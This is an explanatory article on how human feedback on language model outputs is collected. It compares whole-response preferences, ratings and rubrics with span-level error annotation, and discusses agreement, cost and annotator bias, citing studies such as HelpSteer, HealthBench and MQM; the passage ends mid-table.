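# Human feedback on language model outputs: labelling spans or judging whole responses

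## What annotators label and what the labels are for

Human feedback on language models consists of people's judgements of text a model has written. An annotator reads a prompt and the model's full response to it, then attaches a label. The label might be a score out of five, a choice between two responses, or a highlighted phrase marked "incorrect". Developers pay for this work because software has trouble judging many of the qualities they want. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard automatic scores, which count the words a text shares with a human-written one, often fail to match what people think of the text.

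Annotators can judge a whole response or mark parts of it. The choice determines what a developer can learn from the labels, and affects how consistently annotators work and how much they cost.

### Measuring systems and training them

Some labels are used only to evaluate models. To find out which of two systems answers better, a team collects judgements on both and compares the totals, and neither system changes. On the public website Arena, for example, visitors see responses from two anonymous models and pick one or declare a tie. Other labels are used for training, which changes how a model writes. The same judgement can serve either purpose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that companies that show users two answers in a chat product may train later models on the users' choices or only use them to compare the current models.

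*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. First, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt. Where more than one annotator ranked the same responses, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority vote. They then use the results to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a text and outputs a number for how good it is. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers. Training requires judgments on far more responses than annotators could read in time, so, as Chaudhari and colleagues describe it, the reward model stands in for the annotators.

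The most common raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. "Better" is relative here. Lambert stresses that the winning response need not be correct, since both may contain errors. To turn such pairs into scores, developers usually assume a simple link between the scores of two responses and the chance that an annotator prefers one of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives it as

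P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the reward model's score. With equal scores the chance is 50%. If A leads by one point it is about 73%, and by two points about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the annotators' actual choices as well as possible. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the language model on the pairs directly.

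The formula uses only the difference between the two total scores, so a single pair doesn't show which sentence made A better. The reward model has to learn that from patterns across many pairs, and it can learn the wrong pattern. The *Survey* links the small amount of information in each comparison to a known failure, in which reward models give credit to features unrelated to why people preferred a response.

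### Two ways of being fine-grained

Researchers often call feedback "fine-grained", a term that covers two separate choices. The first is how finely to divide the text. The unit, meaning the piece of text that receives one label, can be the whole response, a sentence, a clause, a claim (one checkable statement, of which a sentence may hold several) or a span (any continuous stretch the annotator chooses to mark). The second choice is whether the annotator gives one overall verdict or judges several criteria separately, such as correctness, relevance and completeness.

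Any setting of one can go with any setting of the other:

| | One overall verdict | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | An overall rating or a preference | One rating per criterion, or a rubric |
| Parts of the response | Liked and disliked spans | Spans with error categories |

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, distinguish dividing the text, which they call "density", from dividing quality, which they call "error category". Their question-answering experiment used three categories, each with its own unit of text: clauses for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence; sentences for factual errors; and the whole response for missing information. Their second experiment, on toxic language, divided only the text. An automatic scorer graded the output after every sentence, for toxicity alone.

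A rubric, by contrast, divides quality into separate criteria but leaves the text whole. It is a written list of criteria that someone checks a response against. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten items include that the response names exactly five artefacts, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the writing is well organised. A response with two Egyptian artefacts would fail the item on cultures, but the result would not identify which two artefacts clashed. A ten-item rubric therefore locates a fault in the text no more precisely than a single score does.

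*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much a person judges at once, which for text runs from a single word to an entire task, from the range of values the person can choose, which may be binary, discrete or continuous. Replacing a thumbs-up button with a hundred-point slider changes only the range of values. The person still gives one rating of overall quality for the whole text. The extra detail may also be discarded before training. Lambert describes an early RLHF project that collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to "A or B" to train the reward model.

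### The forms a label can take

Span annotations have more parts than the other kinds of label. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines each one as a start position, an end position, a category from a fixed list and, optionally, a reason. In one of the paper's examples, a weather report forecasts mostly clear skies and strong winds. The claim about clear skies gets the category "contradictory" because the underlying data show rain on Monday and Wednesday, and the claim about wind gets "not checkable" because the data contain no wind speeds.

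Severity is a grade for how bad an error is, usually minor or major. Annotators can record it alongside an error category or instead of one. In the translation task that Kasner and colleagues use, "major" and "minor" are the only categories, so the labels show how serious an error is but not what kind it is.

Ratings and preferences are most familiar as labels for whole responses, although an annotator can also rate a single sentence. A rating places one response on a scale, and a preference compares two responses. They are not quite interchangeable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites survey research from the 1980s in which rating and ranking questionnaires gave similar results for people's overall preferences but captured different, complementary aspects of them.

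The remaining form is the free-text comment. In their survey, Chaudhari and colleagues show its value with an example in which an annotator rejects a model's humorous story about two people in a particular profession. From the rejection alone, the model could learn that humour is wrong, that jokes about professions are wrong, or that stories should not involve individuals. A one-sentence comment would identify the actual objection. The survey also reports that comments took annotators about three times as long as preferences in a summarisation study, and that developers have no straightforward way to use them in RLHF.

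A project can collect both span labels and whole-response judgements. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a single interface in which annotators highlight what they like and dislike in two responses, tick reasons from a list, add optional comments, and then choose the better response.

### One answer, labelled three ways

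Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower went up, how tall it is and whether visitors can climb the stairs. The model returns five sentences (invented here for illustration):

1. Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower between 1887 and 1889.
2. It was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair in Paris.
3. The tower is 450 metres tall.
4. Construction started in 1887 and ended in 1889.
5. Paris also has many charming cafés.

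Sentences 1 and 2 are correct. The tower's real height is 330 metres. Sentence 4 repeats sentence 1, and sentence 5 is irrelevant to the question. The answer also never mentions the stairs, which visitors can climb as far as the second level. Because this last defect is an omission, there is no text to mark.

An annotator who gives one overall rating might choose 2 out of 5. That rating can reflect every defect, including the missing stairs, and is enough to rank this answer below a better one. But it doesn't show why the answer scored low, since a fully accurate answer in an insulting tone could also get a 2. A preference between two answers also misses defects they share. If the other answer gives the right height but also leaves out the stairs, the annotator will probably prefer it, and the label won't reflect the omission.

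With separate criteria, the same annotator might give 2 for correctness, 3 for relevance, 3 for concision and 2 for completeness. A developer can then see that the answer has a factual problem and a gap, but not whether the date or the height is wrong. A rubric written for this one prompt would come closer, because an item such as "gives the height as about 330 metres" would locate the error without anyone marking it. That only works for defects the rubric's writer anticipated. Few people would think to write an item about cafés, and a general item on relevance would not identify the irrelevant sentence.

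Another of Coyne's reasons for separating criteria is that they can call for different annotators. For the height of the tower, developers want people who know the answer or can check it, and disagreement means that somebody is wrong. Whether a friendly aside about Paris is welcome is closer to a matter of taste, so a representative sample of the public may be more useful than experts, and disagreement may simply reflect different preferences. An overall rating combines both kinds of judgment.

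Span annotation of the same answer might look like this:

| Marked span | Category | Severity | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "450 metres" | Incorrect fact | Major | The height is 330 metres |
| "Construction started in 1887 and ended in 1889." | Repetition | Minor | Same as sentence 1 |
| "Paris also has many charming cafés." | Irrelevant | Minor | |

Anyone who wants to correct the answer can start from this table, but it doesn't mention the stairs. Wu and colleagues handled omissions by attaching the label for missing information to the whole response and asking annotators to mark the sentences in the source material that contained what was missing. Their scheme is thus partly a whole-response judgement.

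To turn the marks into a verdict on the whole answer, someone must also decide how many minor errors equal a major one. The unmarked sentences are ambiguous, because the annotator may have checked the World's Fair claim and found it correct, or may not have checked it. CH-Wang and colleagues did not ask their annotators to mark every good and bad feature, so they warn against assuming that an annotator who left something unmarked disagrees with one who marked it.

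### Information, reliability and cost

Chaudhari and colleagues want feedback to be informative, to produce high agreement among annotators and to be easy to give. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and arrived at seven qualities of feedback, including informativeness, precision and ease. In practice, a designer gives up some of one quality to get more of another.

Labels on small units clearly carry more information than judgments of whole responses. A choice between two responses, with no ties allowed, carries at most one bit. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked an average of about five spans per response, nearly all of them dislikes, and ticked almost four attributes for each span. According to the *Survey*, finer labels are also easier for a model to learn from, because they show more precisely which part of the response the score reflects. But labelling small units is tedious,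 and annotators see less context when they judge pieces in isolation.

Two studies suggest that finer labels can be either more or less reliable, depending on what the designer divides. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which of two responses was better and almost none on exact spans. Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on where an error starts and ends, but their annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. They also agreed more on each error category than on pairwise preferences, which the researchers attributed to more concrete definitions. Agreement seems to suffer when annotators choose boundaries freely and to improve when the criteria are well defined.

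Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs roughly a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a judgement by a language model costs less than a cent. Marking spans doesn't always add much to the cost of human labels. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 455 seconds per pair of responses to give spans, reasons and a preference, and 419 seconds to give the preference alone. The difference was only 9%, probably because most of the time went into carefully reading two long responses, which both tasks required. Wu and colleagues report about six minutes and $1.65 per question for either kind of feedback, but in that time annotators compared four responses when giving preferences, and marked and corrected only one when giving spans.

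## Judging a whole response: preferences, ratings and rubric criteria

The same person can judge the same two responses differently depending on whether they state a preference, give ratings or answer a rubric's yes/no questions.

### Preferences with graded strength

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are among the best-documented public collections of preferences. One of them, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Software engineers judged the coding responses, and people with relevant degrees judged the science ones.

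Each annotator read a conversation and two possible responses, then chose a score from −3 to 3. A score of −3 means Response 1 is much better, −2 means better, and −1 means slightly better. The positive scores mean the same for Response 2. The scale has no zero, so an annotator who sees little difference still has to choose one. Annotators could select a separate option if neither response was valid. They also wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

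Three to five people judged each pair independently. To get one label per pair, the researchers first removed any pair that someone had called invalid. They then kept the three scores closest to each other. If those three differed by more than 2 points, they dropped the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 2024 dataset that used the same scale, gives an example with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair would be dropped.

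When five annotators give valid scores, the rule never discards the pair, however badly they disagree. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five scores must favour the same response, and three scores on the same side can differ by at most 2 points. If the scores are −3, −3, −2, 2 and 3, for example, the rule keeps the three negative ones and records −3, "much better", although two of the five annotators preferred the other response.

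This matters for reading the reported agreement. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level that chance alone would produce. The HelpSteer teams use a weighted version that penalises large gaps more than small ones. For the 2025 dataset they report 0.890, after filtering. The 2024 dataset shows what the filter contributes:

| Stage in HelpSteer2-Preference | Weighted kappa |
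|---|---|
| Raw preferences | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three closest scores and dropping wide spreads | 0.843 |
| After also dropping pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Most of the apparent agreement comes from selection. A developer may want this selection in training data, since the remaining labels are less noisy. But a kappa of 0.89 doesn't mean that two new annotators would agree that well on a new pair. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports agreement over all 5,651 of its pairs, each judged by three experts. Two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.43. Agreement was higher on law (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

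The strength grades also need some caution, because a grade such as "much better" may partly reflect which company hired the annotators. In the 2025 data, Wang and colleagues found that scores from one annotation company clustered around −2 and 2, while scores from another, which handled the non-English prompts, clustered around zero. They suspect that the first company had trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, although the non-English prompts may also have been easier.

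### Ratings on one or several criteria

For the original HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 annotators to score responses from 0 to 4 on five criteria. At least three people rated each response, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points.

| Criterion | Initial kappa | Final kappa | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
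| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Between the initial and final figures, the team clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable annotators, kept the three closest ratings and dropped responses on which people still disagreed about helpfulness. In all, it discarded about half of the annotations.

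Coherence still has a low kappa after all this. One likely reason is that the models rarely wrote incoherent text, and the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every response deserves a top score, chance agreement is high, so the low kappa may reflect the lack of variation in the responses more than the annotators' reliability.

The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness is harder to interpret. The researchers take it as a sign that, once all responses are coherent, their helpfulness depends largely on factual accuracy. But the same person gave both scores in one sitting, so annotators may instead have formed a general impression and entered it twice, which would mean the second criterion adds little. An experiment described below suggests that annotators do this.

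Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with pairwise preferences, using experts making aesthetic judgements. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. When the experts compared pairs instead, their rankings were closer to the consensus. Aesthetic taste is probably a hard case, but in other tasks too, a 4 from a generous annotator can mean the same as a 3 from a strict one. HelpSteer2's annotators rated two responses to the same prompt one after the other, partly to keep their scores calibrated.

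*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that human and language model ratings matched best on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. The best number of levels may also vary by criterion. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) ran pilot studies for a dataset of everyday conversations. They settled on five levels for similarity of content and three for similarity of style, because participants found five levels of style confusing. They used yes or no for whether a reply was reasonable. They had also tried asking which of two replies was more reasonable, but people struggled to rank two replies that both made sense, and the forced choice added noise.

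### Whether ratings and preferences agree

Rating responses and comparing them directly can lead to different preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. People rated each response from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two or called them equal. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences, which disagreed with the direct comparisons in about 60% of cases.

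That figure includes several kinds of mismatch. Adding up the cells of their table for the 500 human comparisons gives:

| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from pairs that are tied in one format but not in the other. Two responses can both deserve a 5 even though one is slightly better. Outright reversals are much rarer. However, the 40.6% agreement is not far above chance, since unrelated labels with the same proportions of ties and wins would match about 33% of the time.

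Some of the mismatch also comes from disagreement between people. In the same study, one annotator's preference matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, reduced this problem by giving both tasks to the same people. Thirty-three graduate students rated individual responses and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs, using 720 conversations in total. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

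Agreement between annotators was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. This counts against the common assumption that people are more consistent when they compare responses than when they rate them. When the researchers compared each student's ratings with the same student's preferences, the verdicts matched exactly in 60% of cases and were opposite in 12%, close to the rate of reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data. The students did each task only once, so it isn't clear how many of these reversals come from the format and how many from students changing their minds.

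The two formats also produced disagreement on different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least 3 points apart. The ambiguous items in one format had little overlap with those in the other (0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). Removing them raised kappa to about 0.7 in either format but discarded 10–13% of the data. The items a team removes this way therefore depend heavily on the format it used, not just on how hard they are to judge.

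*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings, much higher than the 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. Part of the gap is probably due to method, because HelpSteer's annotators rated both responses and then chose between them in the same task, with their own ratings fresh in mind, and the labels are filtered averages. Even so, when two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so they evidently saw differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record.

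The choice of format can change which system appears to be better. Bansal and colleagues built two versions of a system that picks the best of 64 responses, one using ratings and the other using rankings. When people evaluated the results by ranking, the ranking-based version improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based version by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the ranking-based version improved by 4.3 points and the rating-based version by 5.0. An evaluation may therefore favour the system trained on labels in the same format.

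### Rubrics and how their points add up

Rubrics move much of the human work to an earlier stage, when somebody writes the criteria.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent example. It has 5,000 health conversations and, according to *Medmarks* (2026), 48,562 distinct criteria. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something a response should do, and negative points penalise something it should avoid.

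A version of the benchmark for public use, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, includes a worked example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The rubric has six criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is indicated | 5 |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 |
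| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
| Recommends consulting a healthcare provider about dosing | 4 |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 |
| Explains things in an overly complex, technical way | −2 |

The grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the points earned divided by the total of the positive points, here 22. A response that does everything right gets 22/22, or 1. One that ignores only the fear of needles gets 16/22, or 0.73. If it also invents clinical information, its score falls to 8/22, or 0.36. A single response can score below zero, but the benchmark clips the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1.

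A language model normally does the grading. This makes it cheap to test a new system, but the scores then depend on which model is the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced OpenAI's grader with another model, and the same system scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides 20 to 43 criteria for each of 101 research questions. One person drafted the question and criteria, another reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. Those weighted 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest cover what is nice to have.

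The quality of the criteria makes a large difference, and even a careful annotator can do little with criteria that cover the wrong things. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used a rubric to decide which of two responses was better. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a Gemini model, when guessing would have given about 50%.

### How far people agree on yes/no criteria

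HealthBench offers the largest test of whether people agree on a narrow question with two possible answers. To check its automatic grader, physicians judged responses against 34 general criteria for important behaviours, such as referring emergencies, that several physicians had validated. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians.

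The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response. Nearly all cases had two graders, so a pair of physicians agreed about 77% of the time. But the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. By this rough calculation, the physicians' agreement was only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

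Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians accounted for just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the combination of conversation, response and criterion. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses but disagreed on borderline ones. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports the same pattern for human graders of physics exams, who disagreed most about partly correct answers.

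Physicians also disagreed more when the conversation lacked information. They split on 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.4% when the prompt was clear but the medical question itself was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Clearer prompts might therefore increase agreement, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

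Agreement in other tests of yes/no criteria ranges from excellent to poor. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers used a rubric to check model answers to Brazilian university entrance questions, and they agreed on 94.5% of 200 items, with a kappa of 0.82. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people graded students' economics answers. Their agreement on a yes/no criterion for argumentation was only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, but it was 0.65 on the summed score. Disagreements on single items partly cancel when the scores are added, so a rubric can give a usable total even when its individual verdicts are unreliable. Agreement therefore needs to be checked item by item if those verdicts will be used to diagnose a response.

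The exam questions had fairly definite answers, while the quality of an argument is much more open to interpretation. That difference probably matters more than the number of options, although yes/no questions often do better in direct comparisons. In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models*, a 2025 study by Google researchers, evaluators agreed more when using yes/no rubrics than when using conventional rating scales, and they needed about half the time. But the yes/no questions were also more numerous and more precise, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of having two options. Sharma and colleagues kept the criteria the same and compared two levels with three. Human and automatic graders agreed about 20 percentage points more often when there were two levels, partly because removing the middle option leaves fewer ways to disagree.

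Requiring a yes or no answer can also hide the fact that a rubric item doesn't apply. Experts who checked rubric items for *RAR^2* (2026) judged 13–15% of them inapplicable to the response. Without a "does not apply" option, an annotator has to answer such items arbitrarily.

Higher agreement isn't always an improvement. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting the disputed parts of rubrics made a panel of language models agree more with each other, but no more with people. Human annotators can also agree and be wrong, for instance if they are all misled by the same feature of a response.

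### Confident wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines such a feature. The models in the study are now old, but its main findings are about the people who judged the outputs.

The researchers first asked which errors affect an overall score. They collected 900 texts, most of them written by language models, in three genres: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, answering yes or no. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating.

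Six of the ten types affected the rating, and refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the information in the prompt had much smaller effects, so a response can contain false statements and still get a good overall rating. The types with no measurable effect, such as harmful content, were very rare in the sample, so the result doesn't show that people ignore them.

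In the second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the responses by giving the models hidden instructions. Some were to write in a cautious and uncertain style or an authoritative and persuasive one. Others were to use simple language, as if speaking to a child, or complex language with long words and technical terms. A separate group of annotators confirmed that the styles came across as intended.

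Crowdworkers again checked the responses for errors. Since a change in style might change the real number of errors, the researchers also checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses that each group marked as containing an error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Factual error: crowdworkers | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
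|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The crowdworkers missed many errors in all five styles. They reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found almost twice as many there as in the cautious ones. The researchers found errors at eleven times the crowdworkers' rate in assertive responses, but at less than twice their rate in cautious ones.

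Complexity had a weaker effect. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in simple text as in complex text, although the researchers found fewer in the complex text. Both assertive and complex wording made people less likely to notice repetition.

The researchers are an imperfect standard because they knew the hypothesis and checked only a subset of the responses. But their knowledge of the hypothesis can't explain why the crowdworkers' figures fell from 7.1% for the cautious style to 2.2% for the assertive style.

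Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings (0.68). It isn't certain that confidence raised the ratings, because better responses may sound more confident. If people do reward confidence, a reward model trained on their preferences could learn to do the same.

### Whether separate criteria remove the bias

Asking about accuracy directly, rather than asking for an overall impression, did not fix this in the second experiment. The crowdworkers answered a separate yes/no question on factual errors, with instructions to judge each criterion independently and to use Wikipedia or Google.

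Hosking and colleagues found further evidence that annotators' overall impression of a response affects how they rate it on separate criteria. They sometimes showed annotators a response that belonged to a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less accurate. Annotators correctly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and more self-contradiction in it.

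Checking for errors also influences the overall rating. Overall ratings from people who had checked for errors correlated more strongly with nearly every error type than ratings from people who had not seen the list. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness is therefore probably high partly because the same person judged both. When Hosking and colleagues gave the two tasks to different people, factual errors had only a small effect on overall quality ratings.

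The crowdworkers may have missed some errors because they spent little time on each pair of responses. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies they took less than three minutes to read two responses and check both for the whole list of errors. Workers moving that quickly may be tempted to trust a confident tone instead of looking things up.

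Specific rubric items could help here, because they reduce the work of checking. An annotator who is asked "Does the response contain factual errors?" has to find and verify every claim, while one who is asked "Does it give the tower's height as about 330 metres?" only has to compare two numbers, so tone is less likely to affect the judgement. The high agreement on exam answers in *BLUEX v2* fits this explanation. By contrast, when annotators labelled responses a second time for *Autorubric* (2026), agreement on a general yes/no question about factual accuracy reached a kappa of 0.62. This evidence is indirect, since these later studies measured agreement and did not vary how assertive the responses were. It suggests that splitting quality into criteria does little by itself, and that the benefit comes from telling annotators the correct answer.

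### Weighing faults and noticing omissions

Despite these weaknesses, whole-response judgments can capture qualities that exist only at the level of the whole response. A refusal, for example, may contain no false statements, repetition or grammatical mistakes, yet be useless to someone who asked a reasonable question. In Hosking and colleagues' study, annotators agreed on refusals more than on any other error, and refusals lowered overall ratings the most. A person can also decide that a small slip hardly matters in an otherwise excellent explanation, or that it ruins a short answer.

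Annotators who judge a whole response can also record what is missing from it. Completeness is the largest category in HealthBench, with 39% of the criteria, ahead of accuracy with 33%. Sharma and colleagues include criteria for things that a well-informed reader would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The best research systems they tested met less than 68% of the criteria on average, and missing these implicit requirements was one of the two main reasons.

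An overall rating reflects an omission only if the annotator notices it, whereas a rubric prompts the annotator to look for one. It helps to give omissions their own rubric items. In *Autorubric*, many disagreements about factual accuracy arose because one annotator counted an omission as a factual error and the other did not.

The trade-offs between faults and merits are also easier to inspect in a rubric than in a preference, which doesn't record them. In the insulin example, a response that meets all four positive criteria but fabricates clinical information gets 14/22, or 0.64. A response that fabricates nothing and covers monitoring and dosing, but leaves out the reason for insulin and the fear of needles, gets 11/22, or 0.50. Many doctors would presumably rank them the other way round, but they can at least see in the rubric which number to change.

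## Marking spans: boundaries, error categories and severity

Two annotators can notice the same mistake but mark it differently if one highlights a single word and the other the whole sentence. A project that collects spans therefore needs rules for where a span starts and ends, as well as a list of error categories and severity levels.

### Where a mark starts and ends

In the answer about the Eiffel Tower, the sentence "The tower is 450 metres tall" contains one mistake. An annotator could reasonably mark "450", "450 metres" or the whole sentence.

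Designers can set the span boundaries themselves by cutting the text into units beforehand, as Wu and colleagues did with sentences and clauses. Annotators then only decide whether a unit contains an error, but the label doesn't show which words are wrong. Free highlighting does show this, but the marks vary more. Software can remove some of the variation. The interface for Scarecrow, a scheme for annotating text from language models, extends every highlight to whole words (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*). *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) lets translators mark single characters instead. Selecting whole words is quicker, but Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. The annotation tool described in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) offers both settings, and annotators who tried it liked being able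 to switch.

Free highlighting also needs a rule on how much text to mark. Dou and colleagues told annotators to choose the smallest span that contains the problem, which here would be "450", because a researcher can later widen a narrow mark to the whole sentence but can't recover the exact words from a wide one. Kocmi and colleagues accepted a highlight of the rough area, which is good enough for counting errors and noting their severity, but not when the length of a mark affects the result. For example, Dou and colleagues measured the share of the text that marks covered, and by that measure GPT-3 repeated itself more than smaller models because its repetitions were longer, not because they were more frequent.

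### Overlapping and repeated errors

If the last sentence of the tower answer had claimed that Paris has no cafés, it would have been both irrelevant and false. In Scarecrow, each span has exactly one category, so the annotator would mark the sentence twice. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) told annotators of translations to record only the most severe error in any stretch of text, or, if two were equally severe, the one whose category came first in the list. In the 2024 translation data that Kasner and colleagues used, spans could not overlap.

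Overlapping marks preserve more information, but they can pile up on bad text. Freitag and colleagues limited annotators to five errors per segment (a passage of one or more sentences). If a segment was too garbled to separate the errors, annotators gave all of it a single label, "Non-translation". The five-error limit saves work, but it makes a segment with five major errors look the same as one with eight.

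Some errors involve two places in the text. Sentence 4 of the tower answer is redundant only because sentence 1 already gave the dates. In Scarecrow, annotators mark a repetition or contradiction and also its antecedent, the earlier passage that it repeats or contradicts. In translation, one wrong choice can force another. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated into German with a verb for typing in data. The wrong verb also led to the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two places for one mistake, and adding up the marks would count it twice. Kocmi and colleagues suggest telling annotators not to spend time on several marks for a single grammatical problem.

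### Omissions and unmarked text

Annotators of translations can record an omission by marking the untranslated words in the source text, as Freitag and colleagues had them do. Kocmi and colleagues added the word "MISSING" to the end of every translation for annotators to mark, partly so that the method would also work for audio and video. Marking "MISSING" records that something was left out but doesn't identify it.

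Annotators often disagree about omissions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) used F1 to measure agreement between people who had annotated the same translations. F1 is 0 when no marks match and 1 when all do. On 2025 data with the "MISSING" tag, it was 0.45 for marks overall and 0.20 for omissions.

An open question has no source text to mark. For the tower answer, an annotator could highlight the part of the prompt about the stairs. That would work for anything the user explicitly asked for, but not for a safety warning that a good answer would include without being asked.

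Unmarked text is also ambiguous, as in the tower example, because even professionals miss errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to review their own earlier marks. The translators kept more than 80% of them and marked additional errors equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. One remedy is to have people also mark what they like, as CH-Wang and colleagues did, although a designer must then define how good a passage has to be to be marked. Another, which takes less work, is to ask annotators at the end whether they have captured all the important errors, as in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026).

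### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Many of these rules come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the most established span scheme in machine translation. It began in European Union research projects in the 2010s as a general list of translation problems, which each project could shorten or extend. The version by Freitag and colleagues has these categories:

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
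| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for addresses, currency, dates, names, telephone numbers or times |
| Ungrouped | Other, source error, non-translation |

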